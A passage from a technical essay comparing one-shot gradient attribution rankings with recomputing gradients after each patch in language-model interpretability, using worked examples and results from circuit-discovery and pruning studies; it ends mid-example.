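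These loops test each candidate with the earlier removals in place, so the measured effects include interactions. However, they visit candidates in a fixed order. If two components are redundant, the loop removes the first one it reaches and keeps the other, even if the other is less useful. Each test also requires its own forward pass.

### How a new gradient collects the interactions

The slope $\partial F/\partial t_i$ is itself a function of how much of every patch is in place. Its derivative with respect to $t_j$ is the pair term $H_{ij}$. Expanding the slope around the base run and moving to $v_S$, where every patch in $S$ is fully applied, gives

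$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(v_S) \approx g_i + \sum_{j \in S} H_{ij}.$$

For input tokens, and for activations patched by shifts, the left side is the new score $r_i(S)$. So, to second order, the new score is the old score plus candidate $i$'s interactions with everything already patched. The diagonal term $H_{ii}$ doesn't appear because candidate $i$ is not yet in $S$.

The effect that candidate $i$ would have if patched next is

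$$F(v_S + v_i) - F(v_S) \approx g_i + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii} + \sum_{j \in S} H_{ij}.$$

The recomputed score omits only $\tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}$, the second-order part of the single-patch error. Recomputing the gradient therefore corrects for interactions with earlier patches but leaves the single-patch error, whereas measuring each patch's effect in isolation removes the single-patch error but ignores interactions. If $F$ is quadratic, both expressions are exact.

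The backward pass gives these sums for all the remaining candidates at once. With 10 patches in place and 990 candidates left, the scores contain 9,900 pair terms, although the calculation never separates them. Comparing successive rounds recovers some of these terms, because patching $j$ changes the score of each remaining candidate $i$ by about $H_{ij}$. If a candidate's positive score falls sharply, it is therefore redundant with the latest patch, and if the score rises sharply, the two are complementary. This comparison doesn't reveal interactions between candidates that are both still unpatched.

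### What the summed scores still miss

Suppose $F$ is quadratic and the loop patches candidates 1 to $k$ in that order. The score of candidate $m$ at the moment of its selection is $g_m + \sum_{j<m} H_{jm}$, so the selected scores add up to

$$\sum_{m=1}^{k} g_m + \sum_{j<m} H_{jm}.$$

This sum contains every pair among the $k$ patches exactly once, regardless of the order in which the loop applied the patches. The true joint effect contains the same terms plus $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m H_{mm}$, so the only remaining error is half the sum of the diagonal terms.

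The two small cases from earlier show this. In $F = 3t_1 + 3t_2 - 3t_1t_2$, the scores at selection are 3 and 0, which add up to the true joint effect of 3. In $F = t_1 + t_1^2 + t_2$, the scores are 1 and 1, which add up to 2, while the joint effect is 3. The difference of 1 is half of $H_{11} = 2$.

Patching several candidates between gradients brings back some of the interaction error. All the scores in a batch come from the same run, so none of them reflects the other patches in that batch. For a quadratic $F$, the error in the summed scores becomes

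$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in S} H_{ii} + \sum_{\text{pairs in the same batch}} H_{ij}.$$

With $k$ patches in batches of $b$, the scores omit $k(b-1)/2$ of the $k(k-1)/2$ pairs. For 20 patches, batches of five omit 40 of the 190 pairs, and a single batch of 20, which is the one-shot ranking, omits them all. This count understates the risk because near-duplicate tokens tend to have similar scores and so are likely to enter the same batch.

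The forward pass in step 2 measures the joint effect of the patches, so there is no need to add up their scores. Errors also don't accumulate, because each round starts from the model's actual state, even when the previous patch improved the metric less than its score predicted. The difference between the measured gain and the score is the single-patch error of the latest patch, given the patches before it. A large difference suggests that gradients are unreliable for similar candidates. If a patch lowers the metric, it can be undone.

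### The same sums from one Hessian-vector product

The interactions with a patched set can also be estimated without running the patched model. Add up the slopes of the patches in $S$ at the base run and differentiate the total with respect to $t_i$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t_i} \sum_{j \in S} \frac{\partial F}{\partial t_j}(0) = \sum_{j \in S} H_{ij}.$$

The right side is entry $i$ of the Hessian-vector product $Hv_S$. The calculation is the same as for a single patch, except that the second backward pass differentiates the summed gradient scores of all the patches in $S$. The dot product of entry $i$ with $\delta_i$ is the sum of candidate $i$'s interactions with the patches in $S$.

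Choosing the next member of a set requires only one sum of pair terms per candidate, not each term separately. A single product gives these sums for all candidates, so a search that makes $k$ patches needs $k-1$ products, one after each patch except the last.

The ranking must include the pair terms here, even though they made a shared product a poor way to correct isolated effects. The direction contains only the patches already in place, so the result for an unpatched candidate has no diagonal term to separate out.

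The product is less accurate than recomputation because it uses the curvature at the base run only. The exact relation is

$$\nabla F(v_S) - \nabla F(0) = \int_0^1 H(s\,v_S)\,v_S\,ds,$$

so recomputation gives the product averaged over the whole path from the base run to the patched run. The two agree if $F$ is quadratic. They can differ badly when three or more patches are redundant. Consider

$$F = 6\left[1 - (1-t_1)(1-t_2)(1-t_3)\right],$$

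where any one patch achieves everything. Each pair term at the base run is −6. With patches 1 and 2 in place, the product predicts a score of $6 - 12 = -6$ for patch 3, as if it would do harm. The recomputed score is 0, which is correct.

The product and the recomputed score also differ when patches set values in several layers. In the chain above, the pair term at the base run is 0 under that convention, so the product leaves the score of $a_2$ at 1 after the patch to $a_1$. The recomputed score is 0 because the new forward pass updates the activations.

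### Five tokens and a budget of two

Suppose that three tokens in the source prompt each supply the same decisive fact, and two others supply smaller, separate pieces of evidence. Patching them into the base run changes the metric by

$$F = 6\left[1 - (1-t_1)(1-t_2)(1-t_3)\right] + 2.5t_4 + 2.4t_5.$$

The task is to find the two patches with the largest joint effect. The metric is linear in each patch alone, so each gradient score equals the effect of applying that patch by itself.

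A one-shot ranking gives each duplicate a score of 6 and picks two of them, but their joint effect is still 6 because the second adds nothing. Measuring each isolated effect exactly would lead to the same choice.

The loop that recomputes the gradient also patches a duplicate first, say token 1. In the patched run, the slope for token 2, $6(1-t_1)(1-t_3)$, is now 0, and the slope for token 3 is 0 for the same reason. Tokens 4 and 5 keep their scores, so the loop picks token 4 next and reaches 8.5, the best result for any of the ten pairs.

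Integrated gradients makes the opposite mistake from the one-shot ranking. In its usual form, the method moves all the tokens together from their base values to their source values and averages each token's slope along the way. When every patch is a fraction $\alpha$ complete, each duplicate has a slope of $6(1-\alpha)^2$, and the average is

$$\int_0^1 6(1-\alpha)^2\,d\alpha = 2.$$

The three duplicates share the credit for their joint effect of 6, so each ranks below tokens 4 and 5. The method picks those two, whose joint effect is 4.9.

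| Token | Gradient score and isolated effect | Integrated gradients, joint path | Recomputed score after patching token 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | already patched |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The comparison changes with the budget.

| Patches allowed | One-shot gradients | Integrated gradients, joint path | Recomputation | Best possible |
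|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

A fixed score that treats the three identical tokens alike can't select the best patches for both a budget of one and a budget of two. The best single patch is one of the duplicates, so all three must rank at the top. The top two tokens are then both duplicates, which is not the best pair. Recomputing the gradient after each patch avoids this because a token's score then depends on the patches already in place.

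Fixed scores are nevertheless the normal way to compare methods. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the circuit for any budget $K$ is the first $K$ members of one ranking. Recomputation fits this protocol too, because the order of its patches is a ranking, and the first $K$ patches give the circuit for budget $K$.

### Dividing credit along a joint path

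For a quadratic $F$ with $n$ candidates, the joint-path score of candidate $i$ is

$$g_i + \frac{1}{2}H_{ii} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} H_{ij}.$$

It includes the diagonal correction that recomputation lacks, but it splits each interaction equally between the two patches involved and counts interactions with every candidate, including those that will never be patched. A recomputed score includes the full interaction with each patch already made and none with the remaining candidates.

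The equal division makes the joint-path scores add up to the effect of patching everything, which is 10.9 in the example. Like the shares in *DeltaTrace*, they show how the whole prompt produced an answer but don't identify which two tokens to patch. Zhang and Wang point out that joint-path scores include interactions between components, which readers may mistake for individual effects. The isolated-path version used in their tests avoids this, but in the five-token example it would again result in picking two duplicates.

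The joint path also passes through unusual inputs, in which every token is a blend of two embeddings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by starting the path from the embedding of a mask token, in a model trained to fill in masked text. That model has learned to treat the mask as missing information, whereas ordinary language models have not learned to treat padding tokens or zero vectors that way. The training covers both ends of the path but may not cover the blends between them. Recomputation takes gradients only at runs in which each patch is either fully in place or absent, so every position holds a real token, though the combination of the two prompts may still be odd.

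### EAP-IG

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies the joint path to edges, the connections between a model's components. Its method, EAP-IG, is meant for cases where the gradient at the base run is zero or close to it, as it always is with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. EAP-IG interpolates all the input embeddings together, averages the gradient over $m$ points, and multiplies the result by the change in the activation that the edge carries.

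Hanna and colleagues use five points, which include the base run but not the source run. In the five-token example, $m$ points spaced in this way give each duplicate a score of

$$2 + \frac{3}{m} + \frac{1}{m^2}.$$

With five points the score is 2.64, so the method picks two duplicates, as the one-shot gradient does. With eight or more, the score falls below 2.4 and the method picks tokens 4 and 5. With seven, the score is 2.45, which happens to fall between the scores of tokens 4 and 5, so the method picks the best pair.

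After scoring the edges, Hanna and colleagues select them with a greedy search. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit built so far, which keeps the circuit connected. Like recomputing the gradient after each patch, the search proceeds one step at a time, but it never updates the scores, so adding one edge doesn't lower the score of another that does the same job.

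The circuits were tested on six tasks in GPT-2 small by patching every edge outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remained, with 1 meaning all of it. EAP-IG matched or beat the plain gradient throughout. On subject-verb agreement, the plain gradient's circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they contained 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP. On the name task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by measuring each edge's effect in isolation exceeded 0.8.

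The improvement did not come from consistently better estimates of isolated effects. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the measured effects than the plain gradient's did, above 0.8 on every task, but its average errors were not consistently smaller. It also ranked the full list of edges less accurately, and matched the measured ranking better only among roughly the top 50 edges.

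These mixed results fit the formula for a joint path. Its scores include shares of interactions, so they would not converge on isolated effects no matter how many points one used. The match is only approximate for internal edges, because the embeddings move in a straight line while the activations above them do not. As further support, averaging the gradients at just the base and source runs did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. For a quadratic metric, that average gives exactly the same score as the full path.

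EAP-IG remains in use because one set of gradients serves every component. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives this reason for using it in a large comparison of circuits. A related method interpolates internal activations instead of inputs. Hanna and Mueller (2024) used it in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* to find the internal features behind a model's reading of ambiguous sentences, averaging gradients at ten values between a feature's activation and zero.

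As written, their formula moves one feature alone, which would estimate its isolated effect. But they also say that the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of features, which is possible only if many features move at once. Hanna and colleagues describe the original version of the method as moving many activations at once, with a separate set of passes for each group that the model computes in parallel. If so, the scores would include half of each interaction within a group.

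### Paths that adapt to the model

Two other methods are closer to recomputation because they compute a new gradient at each step and use it to choose the next step. Kapishnikov et al. (2021) developed *Guided Integrated Gradients* to remove noise from maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier. They traced some of the noise to points on the straight path where irrelevant pixels have large gradients.

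Their method starts from a baseline such as a black image. At each step it finds the 10 percent of unfinished pixels with the smallest absolute gradients and moves only those towards their values in the real image. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats this until every pixel has reached its real value. A pixel's score is the change in the output that accumulates while that pixel moves, so the scores add up to the total change in the output.

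The method moves tokens in the reverse of the order in which recomputation patches them. In the five-token example, with each token treated as one feature, it moves token 5 first, then token 4, and the duplicates last. If one duplicate gets ahead of the other two, their slopes fall below its slope, so they move next and catch up. All three finish together, each with a score of 2. The scores are the same as those from ordinary integrated gradients, and the top two tokens are again 4 and 5.

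On ImageNet photographs, Guided Integrated Gradients raised agreement with human annotations from 0.655 to 0.712 for one classifier, where 1 is perfect agreement. On retinal scans, agreement fell from 0.833 to 0.619, but it rose to 0.863 when Kapishnikov and colleagues forced the path to return to the straight line at 20 points. They tested only images, and agreement with an annotator's outline of an object doesn't show whether a set of features has a large joint effect.

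In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied an adaptive path to edges in language models. They observed that the gradient stayed close to zero over roughly the first and last fifths of the straight path, so some of EAP-IG's five points contributed almost nothing. Their method instead takes five steps, each moving the activations in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output with the source activations, and averages the gradients along the way.

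In GPT-2 small, with 97.5 percent of the edges left out of the circuit, the method preserved 80.1 percent of the model's behaviour on the name task, compared with 62.4 percent for EAP-IG and 56.9 percent for the plain gradient. On the greater-than task, the method preserved 99.8 percent, compared with 96.3 percent for the plain gradient.

The explanation for the gain is less certain than the gain. The metric really doesn't change on flat stretches of the path, so they are not an error in integrated gradients. They matter mainly because, with only five points, any that fall there leave too few for the rest of the path. The adaptive path also doesn't guarantee that the scores add up to the total effect. Its update divides each gradient by its length, so every step has length one, and nothing makes the path end at the source activations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found that taking more than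 five steps sometimes made the circuits worse, which they attribute partly to unstable gradients near the end of the path.

The method calculates several gradients along the path, but it selects edges only once the path is complete, when it ranks them by absolute score and keeps the top $n$. Two edges with the same function at every point on the path still receive the same score, and keeping one does not affect whether the method also keeps the other.

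## What experiments show about ranking once and ranking repeatedly

A direct test of recomputation would rank the same candidates twice with the same gradient score, once using only the gradient from the unpatched run and once using a new gradient after each patch. It would then make the same number of patches from each ranking and compare the measured joint effects. The closest experiments each also change something else, such as the score, the kind of candidate, or whether the model is retrained between rounds.

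In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues patch the top $K$ attention heads of GPT-2 small together and measure how much of the model's performance remains, on six tasks and for many values of $K$. On four of the tasks, patching the top ten heads from their own method reduced performance more than patching the top ten from any of three versions of edge attribution patching. On the name task, the top ten heads from both their method and EAP-IG all belonged to the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped, so agreement with that circuit could not distinguish the two methods. Adding a curve for a recomputed order to the same plots would directly compare ranking once with ranking repeatedly.

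### Deleting tokens from written reasoning

The closest evidence on tokens comes from *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) shortened the reasoning that language models write before an answer. They used an exact greedy search that deletes tokens instead of replacing them. At each step, it deletes the token whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the remaining reasoning and the answer.

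They used this procedure to test whether tokens keep the same importance as the text shrinks. On 1,000 school arithmetic problems with Qwen2.5-7B, they checked how well a ranking predicted which tokens the search would delete next. A ranking measured one stage earlier, when the text was longer by a tenth of its original length, consistently predicted the deletions better than a ranking measured once on the full text. The gap was especially clear at intermediate lengths.

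This shows that the effect of deleting a token depends on which others have already been deleted. It is weaker evidence that repeated ranking finds a better set, because the experiment measures agreement with the greedy search's choices. That measure favors an up-to-date ranking, whose top token is by definition the next one the search deletes. Comparing the sets would require deleting the same number of tokens in the old ranking's order and measuring the likelihood that remains.

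Singh and Hakkani-Tür indirectly compared sets in another experiment. They trained a weaker model, Llama2-7B, on shortened reasoning and tested it on new problems. Greedy deletion led to higher accuracy than four baselines at the same length. The baselines used attention, token predictability, importance labels derived from GPT-4, or no importance information. None of them measures a token's effect on the likelihood, so greedy deletion's advantage could come from a better way of scoring tokens rather than from repeating the measurement.

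One of their results suggests that much of the ordering can be found without repeated deletion. They trained a small network on just 200 problems to predict the likelihood after a token's deletion, using only how much attention that token received from later ones. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the actual likelihoods. But they did not test whether tokens chosen by this network would make as good a set.

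Measuring tokens in groups also seems to help. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) scores prompt tokens by repeatedly replacing a random 30 percent of them with plausible alternatives from another language model, RoBERTa. When the probability of the original next word falls, the replaced tokens' scores rise and the other tokens' scores fall. The process stops once the model can have the lowest-scoring 70 percent of tokens replaced and still rank that word among its top three predictions.

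Zhao and Shan tested six GPT and OPT models on three kinds of text and report that ReAGent's scores were consistently more faithful than those of seven other methods, including gradients multiplied by embeddings and integrated gradients. Each round of ReAGent starts again from the full prompt, so it is not recomputation in the sense used here. Like COAR's coefficients for network components, its scores reflect a token's effect when other tokens are missing too. The faithfulness test blanks out parts of every embedding in proportion to the scores, so it doesn't compare sets of $k$ tokens.

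### Older searches over words

Recomputing a gradient after each change to a text is an old idea. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked classifiers with a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts after each flip and extends each of them using a new gradient. Making $r$ flips takes about $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. With $b = 1$, the search is greedy and matches the loop of patching and rescoring. Greedy and beam search both recompute gradients, so comparing them tests how many alternatives to keep.

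Feng and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, worked in the opposite direction, removing the least important word first. Their method, input reduction, scores the remaining words again after each removal and continues for as long as the model gives the same answer. Often only one or two words remained. For example, it reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model gave the same answer with higher confidence.

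The scores also changed as words were removed. In one example, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after only one other word was removed. A ranking made at the start could not have reflected this change. The experiment was designed to expose odd behaviour in the models, so it did not measure how much better repeated ranking does than removing the same number of words at once.

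*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa and colleagues, 2021) also uses an exact greedy search, but adds tokens instead of removing them. Its method, called greedy rationales, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the token that most raises the probability of the word the model predicted. It stops when that word becomes the most likely one.

The training data of ordinary language models rarely includes text with most of its words missing, so Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to handle gaps. Zhao and Shan object that this takes too much computation for large models and that the rationale may explain the fine-tuned model instead of the original. They compared ReAGent with greedy search only on the smallest GPT-2 model in their study.

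### Recomputed gradients for attention heads

Guo and Sheridan's *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) is the nearest experiment on network components because it recomputes gradients after each removal in a transformer. They remove the attention head with the lowest score, run the smaller model again, and rescore the remaining heads. A head's score is the product of the sizes of the gradients for its query, key and value weights.

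The table shows their results for four models. The head counts follow from the parameter counts before and after pruning. ALBERT uses the same 12 heads in every layer, so removing one affects all 12 layers.

| Model | Task | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Sentiment of financial text | 117 of 144 | 96.82% | 90.08% |
| ALBERT | Inference between sentences | 3 of 12 | 84.48% | 77.76% |
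| RoBERTa | Sentiment of tweets | 245 of 384 | 87.80% | 86.40% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Identifying the language | 105 of 144 | 99.73% | 90.97% |

Accuracy fell more slowly with the recomputed gradient ranking than with a fixed ranking in all four models. But the fixed ranking used attention entropy, a gradient-free measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, so the two methods differ in both the score they use and whether they recompute it. The comparison did not include the same gradient score calculated once, which would isolate the effect of recomputing it.

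Guo and Sheridan also show that removing one head changes the gradients of other heads, including some in other layers. Recomputation can help only if such changes occur, but they may be too small to alter the choice of heads. Their score is also limited as evidence about patching because it uses the size of the gradient without the change that a patch would make, so it doesn't estimate the effect of removing a head.

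### Removing whole layers

Several experiments on layers use the same scoring method throughout and vary only whether researchers recompute the scores. These experiments use measured effects, learned weights or other scores instead of gradients, and a layer is a far larger part of the model than one token position.

*Two-Stage Regularization-Based Structured Pruning for LLMs* (2025) removed eight of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers according to learned weights. Learning the weights again after each removal gave a perplexity of 7.08, while learning them once gave 9.26. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Average accuracy on other tasks was 60.57 percent with repeated ranking and 56.19 percent with a single ranking.

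The single ranking tended to choose consecutive layers. Removing any one of them had little effect, but removing them all did much more damage, because a layer became more important once its neighbours were gone. These removals are complementary in the same way as masking several words that carry the same information.

*Lightweight and Post-Training Structured Pruning for On-Device Large Lanaguage Models* (2025) reports that, in the same model, the single and repeated rankings were identical when fewer than three layers were removed. When six were removed, perplexity was almost twice as high with the single ranking as with the repeated one.

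*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed a quarter of the layers and found that its iterative method did better overall than every one-shot method, but the one-shot version was marginally ahead on a few datasets, including HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. The paper suggests that this may be because the scoring data differed from the test data. If so, repeated ranking could fit the scoring data more closely without choosing better layers for new data.

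Another possible cause is damage to the model that does the scoring. *Prune&Comp* (2025) argues that rescoring captures second-order interactions, but that removing each layer makes the next assessment less reliable. It therefore compensates the model for each lost layer before scoring the rest.

A simple rule can also compete with elaborate scores. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024), which studies pruning followed by fine-tuning, found that removing layers from the end of the network gave stable and superior results across several models. This rule always removes consecutive layers, which was identified as the problem in the experiment on learned weights, so removing consecutive layers is not always a mistake. Fine-tuning may repair the damage, or removing the last layers may do less damage than removing consecutive layers elsewhere.

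### ACDC and the recovery of known circuits

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an automated circuit discovery algorithm that tests a network's edges one after another with exact measurements. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) describes ACDC as greedy search and argues that a one-step gradient ranking is likely to find worse circuits.

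Syed and colleagues found the reverse. They tested how many edges each method recovered from the circuits that researchers had mapped for the name, docstring and greater-than tasks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) ranks all edges once by the absolute value of their gradient scores and keeps the top $k$. They varied the number of edges that each method kept and plotted the share of circuit edges found against the share of non-circuit edges included. EAP had the largest area under this curve on two tasks, and ACDC with Kullback-Leibler divergence did better on the third.

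EAP's ranking separated the circuits well. On the name task, only six edges outside the published circuit had an average score above 0.25 or below −0.25. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes EAP's success to the order of the edges mattering more than the accuracy of their scores, which correlated only modestly with measured effects.

The result shows that a one-shot gradient ranking can identify the parts of a circuit better than an algorithm that measures each edge separately. But ACDC differs from EAP in other ways, so the result doesn't show that ranking once beats recomputing the same ranking. ACDC tests edges one at a time and keeps any whose effect exceeds a threshold, so it never compares the remaining edges to find the best one.

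The two methods can also treat signs differently. EAP ranks edges by absolute score, so it keeps those that strongly lower the correct answer's logit, such as the edges of the negative name movers, which belong to the published circuit. A threshold on the signed change in the logit difference would remove these edges, since patching them increases that difference. Their removal would count as a mistake on the benchmark, even though interactions did not cause it.

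More importantly, recovering a published circuit is a different goal from finding a small set with a large joint effect, and a method can score lower on the benchmark because it leaves out redundant components. When two edges can replace each other, ACDC may keep only one. If the published circuit contains both, the missing edge counts as an error, even though the smaller circuit may work almost as well. This could realistically happen with the name circuit, which contains several backup heads.

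Syed and colleagues warn that circuits found by people are an imperfect standard. Hanna and colleagues judged circuits on the name task by how much behaviour they preserved, and those chosen by measuring effects in isolation did better than those chosen by gradients. This reverses the advantage of gradient scores, but both rankings were still fixed.

Later evidence doesn't show a general advantage for retesting either. *Explaining the Explainer* compares its own method with Iterative Patching, which sweeps through the layers and retests candidates after each removal, in a transformer that writes mathematical formulas. Iterative Patching found larger circuits, and two of them gave incorrect results on new data, while none of the circuits found by the paper's own method did.

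### Pruning weights and the collapse of a layer

Research on weight pruning has the clearest explanation of how a single ranking can fail. SNIP, introduced by Lee, Ajanthan and Torr in 2018, removes weights before training. Its score for a weight $\theta$ is

$$\left|\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the loss. This is the absolute gradient score for setting the weight to zero. SNIP computes all the scores once and removes every weight below a cutoff.

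In *Progressive Skeletonization*, de Jorge and colleagues (2020) found that pruning methods that rank weights only once fail when they remove more than about 95 percent of the weights, and sometimes do worse than random pruning. They tested two versions that repeat the ranking. Iterative SNIP removes weights in stages and recomputes the scores after each one. FORCE does the same but lets removed weights return if their new scores are high enough. The repeated versions removed up to 99.5 percent of the weights and left networks that could still be trained.

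A single ranking can fail through layer collapse, in which pruning removes every weight in one layer while leaving weights in others. No signal can then pass through that layer. Tanaka and colleagues (2020) designed SynFlow to prevent this. SynFlow replaces all weights with their absolute values, sends an input of ones through the network, and sums the outputs to get $R$. Each weight's score is $\theta\,\partial R/\partial\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weight's absolute value.

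In a plain network without biases, $R$ is linear in the weights of any one layer when the other layers stay fixed. It follows that

$$\sum_{\theta \in \text{layer}} \theta\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta} = R$$

for every layer. Large layers divide the same total among more weights, so their average score is lower. Suppose one layer has 100 weights and another has 10,000, with equal scores inside each layer. If $R = 1$, each weight in the small layer scores 0.01 and each weight in the large layer scores 0.0001. A single ranking that keeps 100 weights keeps the whole small layer and deletes the large one.

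Recomputation prevents this because it redivides a layer's total score among the surviving weights. When only 1,000 weights remain in the large layer, each has a tenth of a small-layer weight's score instead of a hundredth. The last weight in a layer would have the layer's entire score, so no weight elsewhere could score higher. Removing one weight at a time therefore cannot empty a layer while other layers still have more than one weight. SynFlow approximates this by pruning in many rounds, and Tanaka and colleagues tested it with up to 99.99 percent of the weights removed.

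Layer collapse is an extreme interaction, since a network can lose any single weight in a layer but not the whole layer. The equivalent failure for tokens is removing every copy of a fact because each copy scores low while the others are present. But tokens have no conservation rule that guarantees the last copy's gradient will rise before that copy is removed.

Frankle and colleagues (2020) later shuffled the positions of the removed weights within each layer, in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*. Accuracy after training stayed the same or improved for SNIP and SynFlow, which means the methods had mainly found useful proportions to remove from each layer, not particular weights. Their success is therefore little evidence about whether recomputation would identify particular tokens.

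### Retraining between rounds

Many pruning experiments retrain the model between rounds, but attribution never does. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared pruning in a single round with pruning in repeated rounds, using the same score and final number of weights. A single round could do better in convolutional image networks and when removing a small share of the weights. Repeated rounds were better for transformers and when removing a large share.

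The iteratively pruned networks had several chances to adapt to pruning, so new scores alone cannot explain this pattern. Repeated rounds also worked better for scores based on second derivatives, which is consistent with curvature estimates becoming less accurate as pruning moves the model away from the point where they were calculated.

In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) reduced the width of a 15-billion-parameter model's residual stream from 6,144 to 4,096 numbers by removing those with the smallest activations. They did this in one, two or four rounds, rescoring before each, and reported results before and after retraining.

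| Rounds of scoring and removal | Loss before retraining | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.43 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 5.24 | 1.92 |

They conclude that repeated scoring brings no benefit, which is right if retraining follows. The results before retraining are more relevant to attribution, and they are inconsistent, with two rounds worse than one and four better. The score may partly explain this, because it measures the size of an activation and not its effect on the output. New scores therefore might not show that one channel had become more important after another was removed.

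Their other experiments show how much the training schedule can affect results. Removing 16 layers and then training once worked better than training after each removal, even when the repeated schedule used far more data. But they got a better 4-billion-parameter model by first pruning to 8 billion parameters and retraining. That model scored 42.45 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 37.81 for the model pruned directly to 4 billion. Neither comparison isolates the effect of ranking again.

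### Removing training examples

Choosing which training examples to remove is closer to token attribution because both seek a set with a large joint effect. The counterpart of the gradient score is the influence function, which estimates how a model would change without one example. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu et al., 2024) studies the usual practice of calculating all the influences once and taking the top $k$.

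They proved that this can fail even in linear regression, both because the influence estimates are inaccurate and because the effects of removing individual examples do not add up to the effect of removing them together. An adaptive version removes the top example, updates the model, and estimates the influences again. This partly solved the problem in theory and improved results in their experiments on regression, classification and nonlinear neural networks.

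A small regression shows when it matters to recompute the ranking after each removal. A line through the origin, fitted to eight points at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and two identical outliers at $x = 3$, $y = 3$, has slope $18/26 = 0.692$. Removing one outlier lowers the slope to $9/17 = 0.529$, a change of −0.163. Removing the other then lowers it to 0, a change of −0.529. The second outlier's effect is more than three times what it would be if removed alone, because either outlier keeps the slope high while it remains in the data. If the outliers were unequal, a one-shot ranking could put the larger one first and an unrelated example second, ahead of the other outlier.

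These results support recomputation more directly than those on weight pruning, because they concern choosing individual items and use the same kind of score with and without updating. The analogy is limited, though, because updating after a removal changes the model's parameters, while a token patch changes only the activations of a fixed model.

### The case for one-shot ranking

The practical argument for ranking tokens once is that patch effects are nearly additive, that selecting tokens requires only the right order, and that researchers will check the top candidates anyway. Each claim holds under some conditions.

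Additivity is most plausible when the budget is small and few candidates matter. In LLaMA2-7B, repeated ranking made no difference until researchers removed at least three layers. ContextCite's additive models of sentences are consistent with this, and COAR shows that sums of isolated effects become poor predictors as more components are removed. But the number of patches is not a reliable guide by itself, because two copies of the same decisive token are enough to make additivity fail with a budget of two. The layer experiments don't measure how often prompts contain such copies.

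Selecting the top $k$ depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing. But gradient scores do not always get the order right. Zhang and Wang compared gradient rankings of heads with rankings by measured isolated effects and found Kendall correlations from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on a factual task in Gemma-2-2B. If no scores are tied, this means 68 to 86 percent of all pairs of heads were in the right order. Most mistakes may involve unimportant heads, since on the name task in GPT-2, gradient scores identified 19 of the 20 heads with the largest measured effects.

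Even a perfect ranking of tokens by their effects when patched alone can be the wrong order for patching them as a set, as the five-token example showed. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for the ranking with the best insertion curve, which tracks how close the output gets to its original value as features are restored one by one. The paper calls additivity a restrictive assumption. Recomputing the gradient after each patch also produces a ranking, so the argument that order is enough supports ranking in general, not ranking from a single gradient in particular.

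Checking the top candidates one at a time corrects only single-patch errors, so a joint check is better. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) calculates its attributions once and removes contributions to an attention score in the order those attributions give. It recalculates the attention weight after each removal and stops when the weight falls below a threshold. Interactions therefore affect where the removal stops but not the order.

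Running a more careful search on a shortlist from a one-shot ranking can improve the result. When Syed and colleagues applied ACDC to the edges that EAP had kept on the docstring task, the combination recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses the same approach, but its second stage learns which edges to keep. In both cases, the one-shot ranking only has to include the right candidates, and the later search can account for interactions among them.

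The shortlist must then be longer than the largest group of redundant candidates. In the earlier example with three copies of a decisive token, a shortlist of three contains only the copies, and no search within it can raise the metric by more than 6. A shortlist of four also includes token 4, so a search can find the best pair and reach 8.5.

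## Where recomputation still picks the wrong tokens

A recomputed score includes a candidate's interactions with the patches already in place, but not with patches made later. It also still contains the error in estimating the effect of patching that candidate alone. Either problem can make the loop pick tokens outside the best set.

### Pairs that do nothing until both are in place

Suppose the budget is two patches and the metric changes by

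$$F = t_3 + 5t_1t_2.$$

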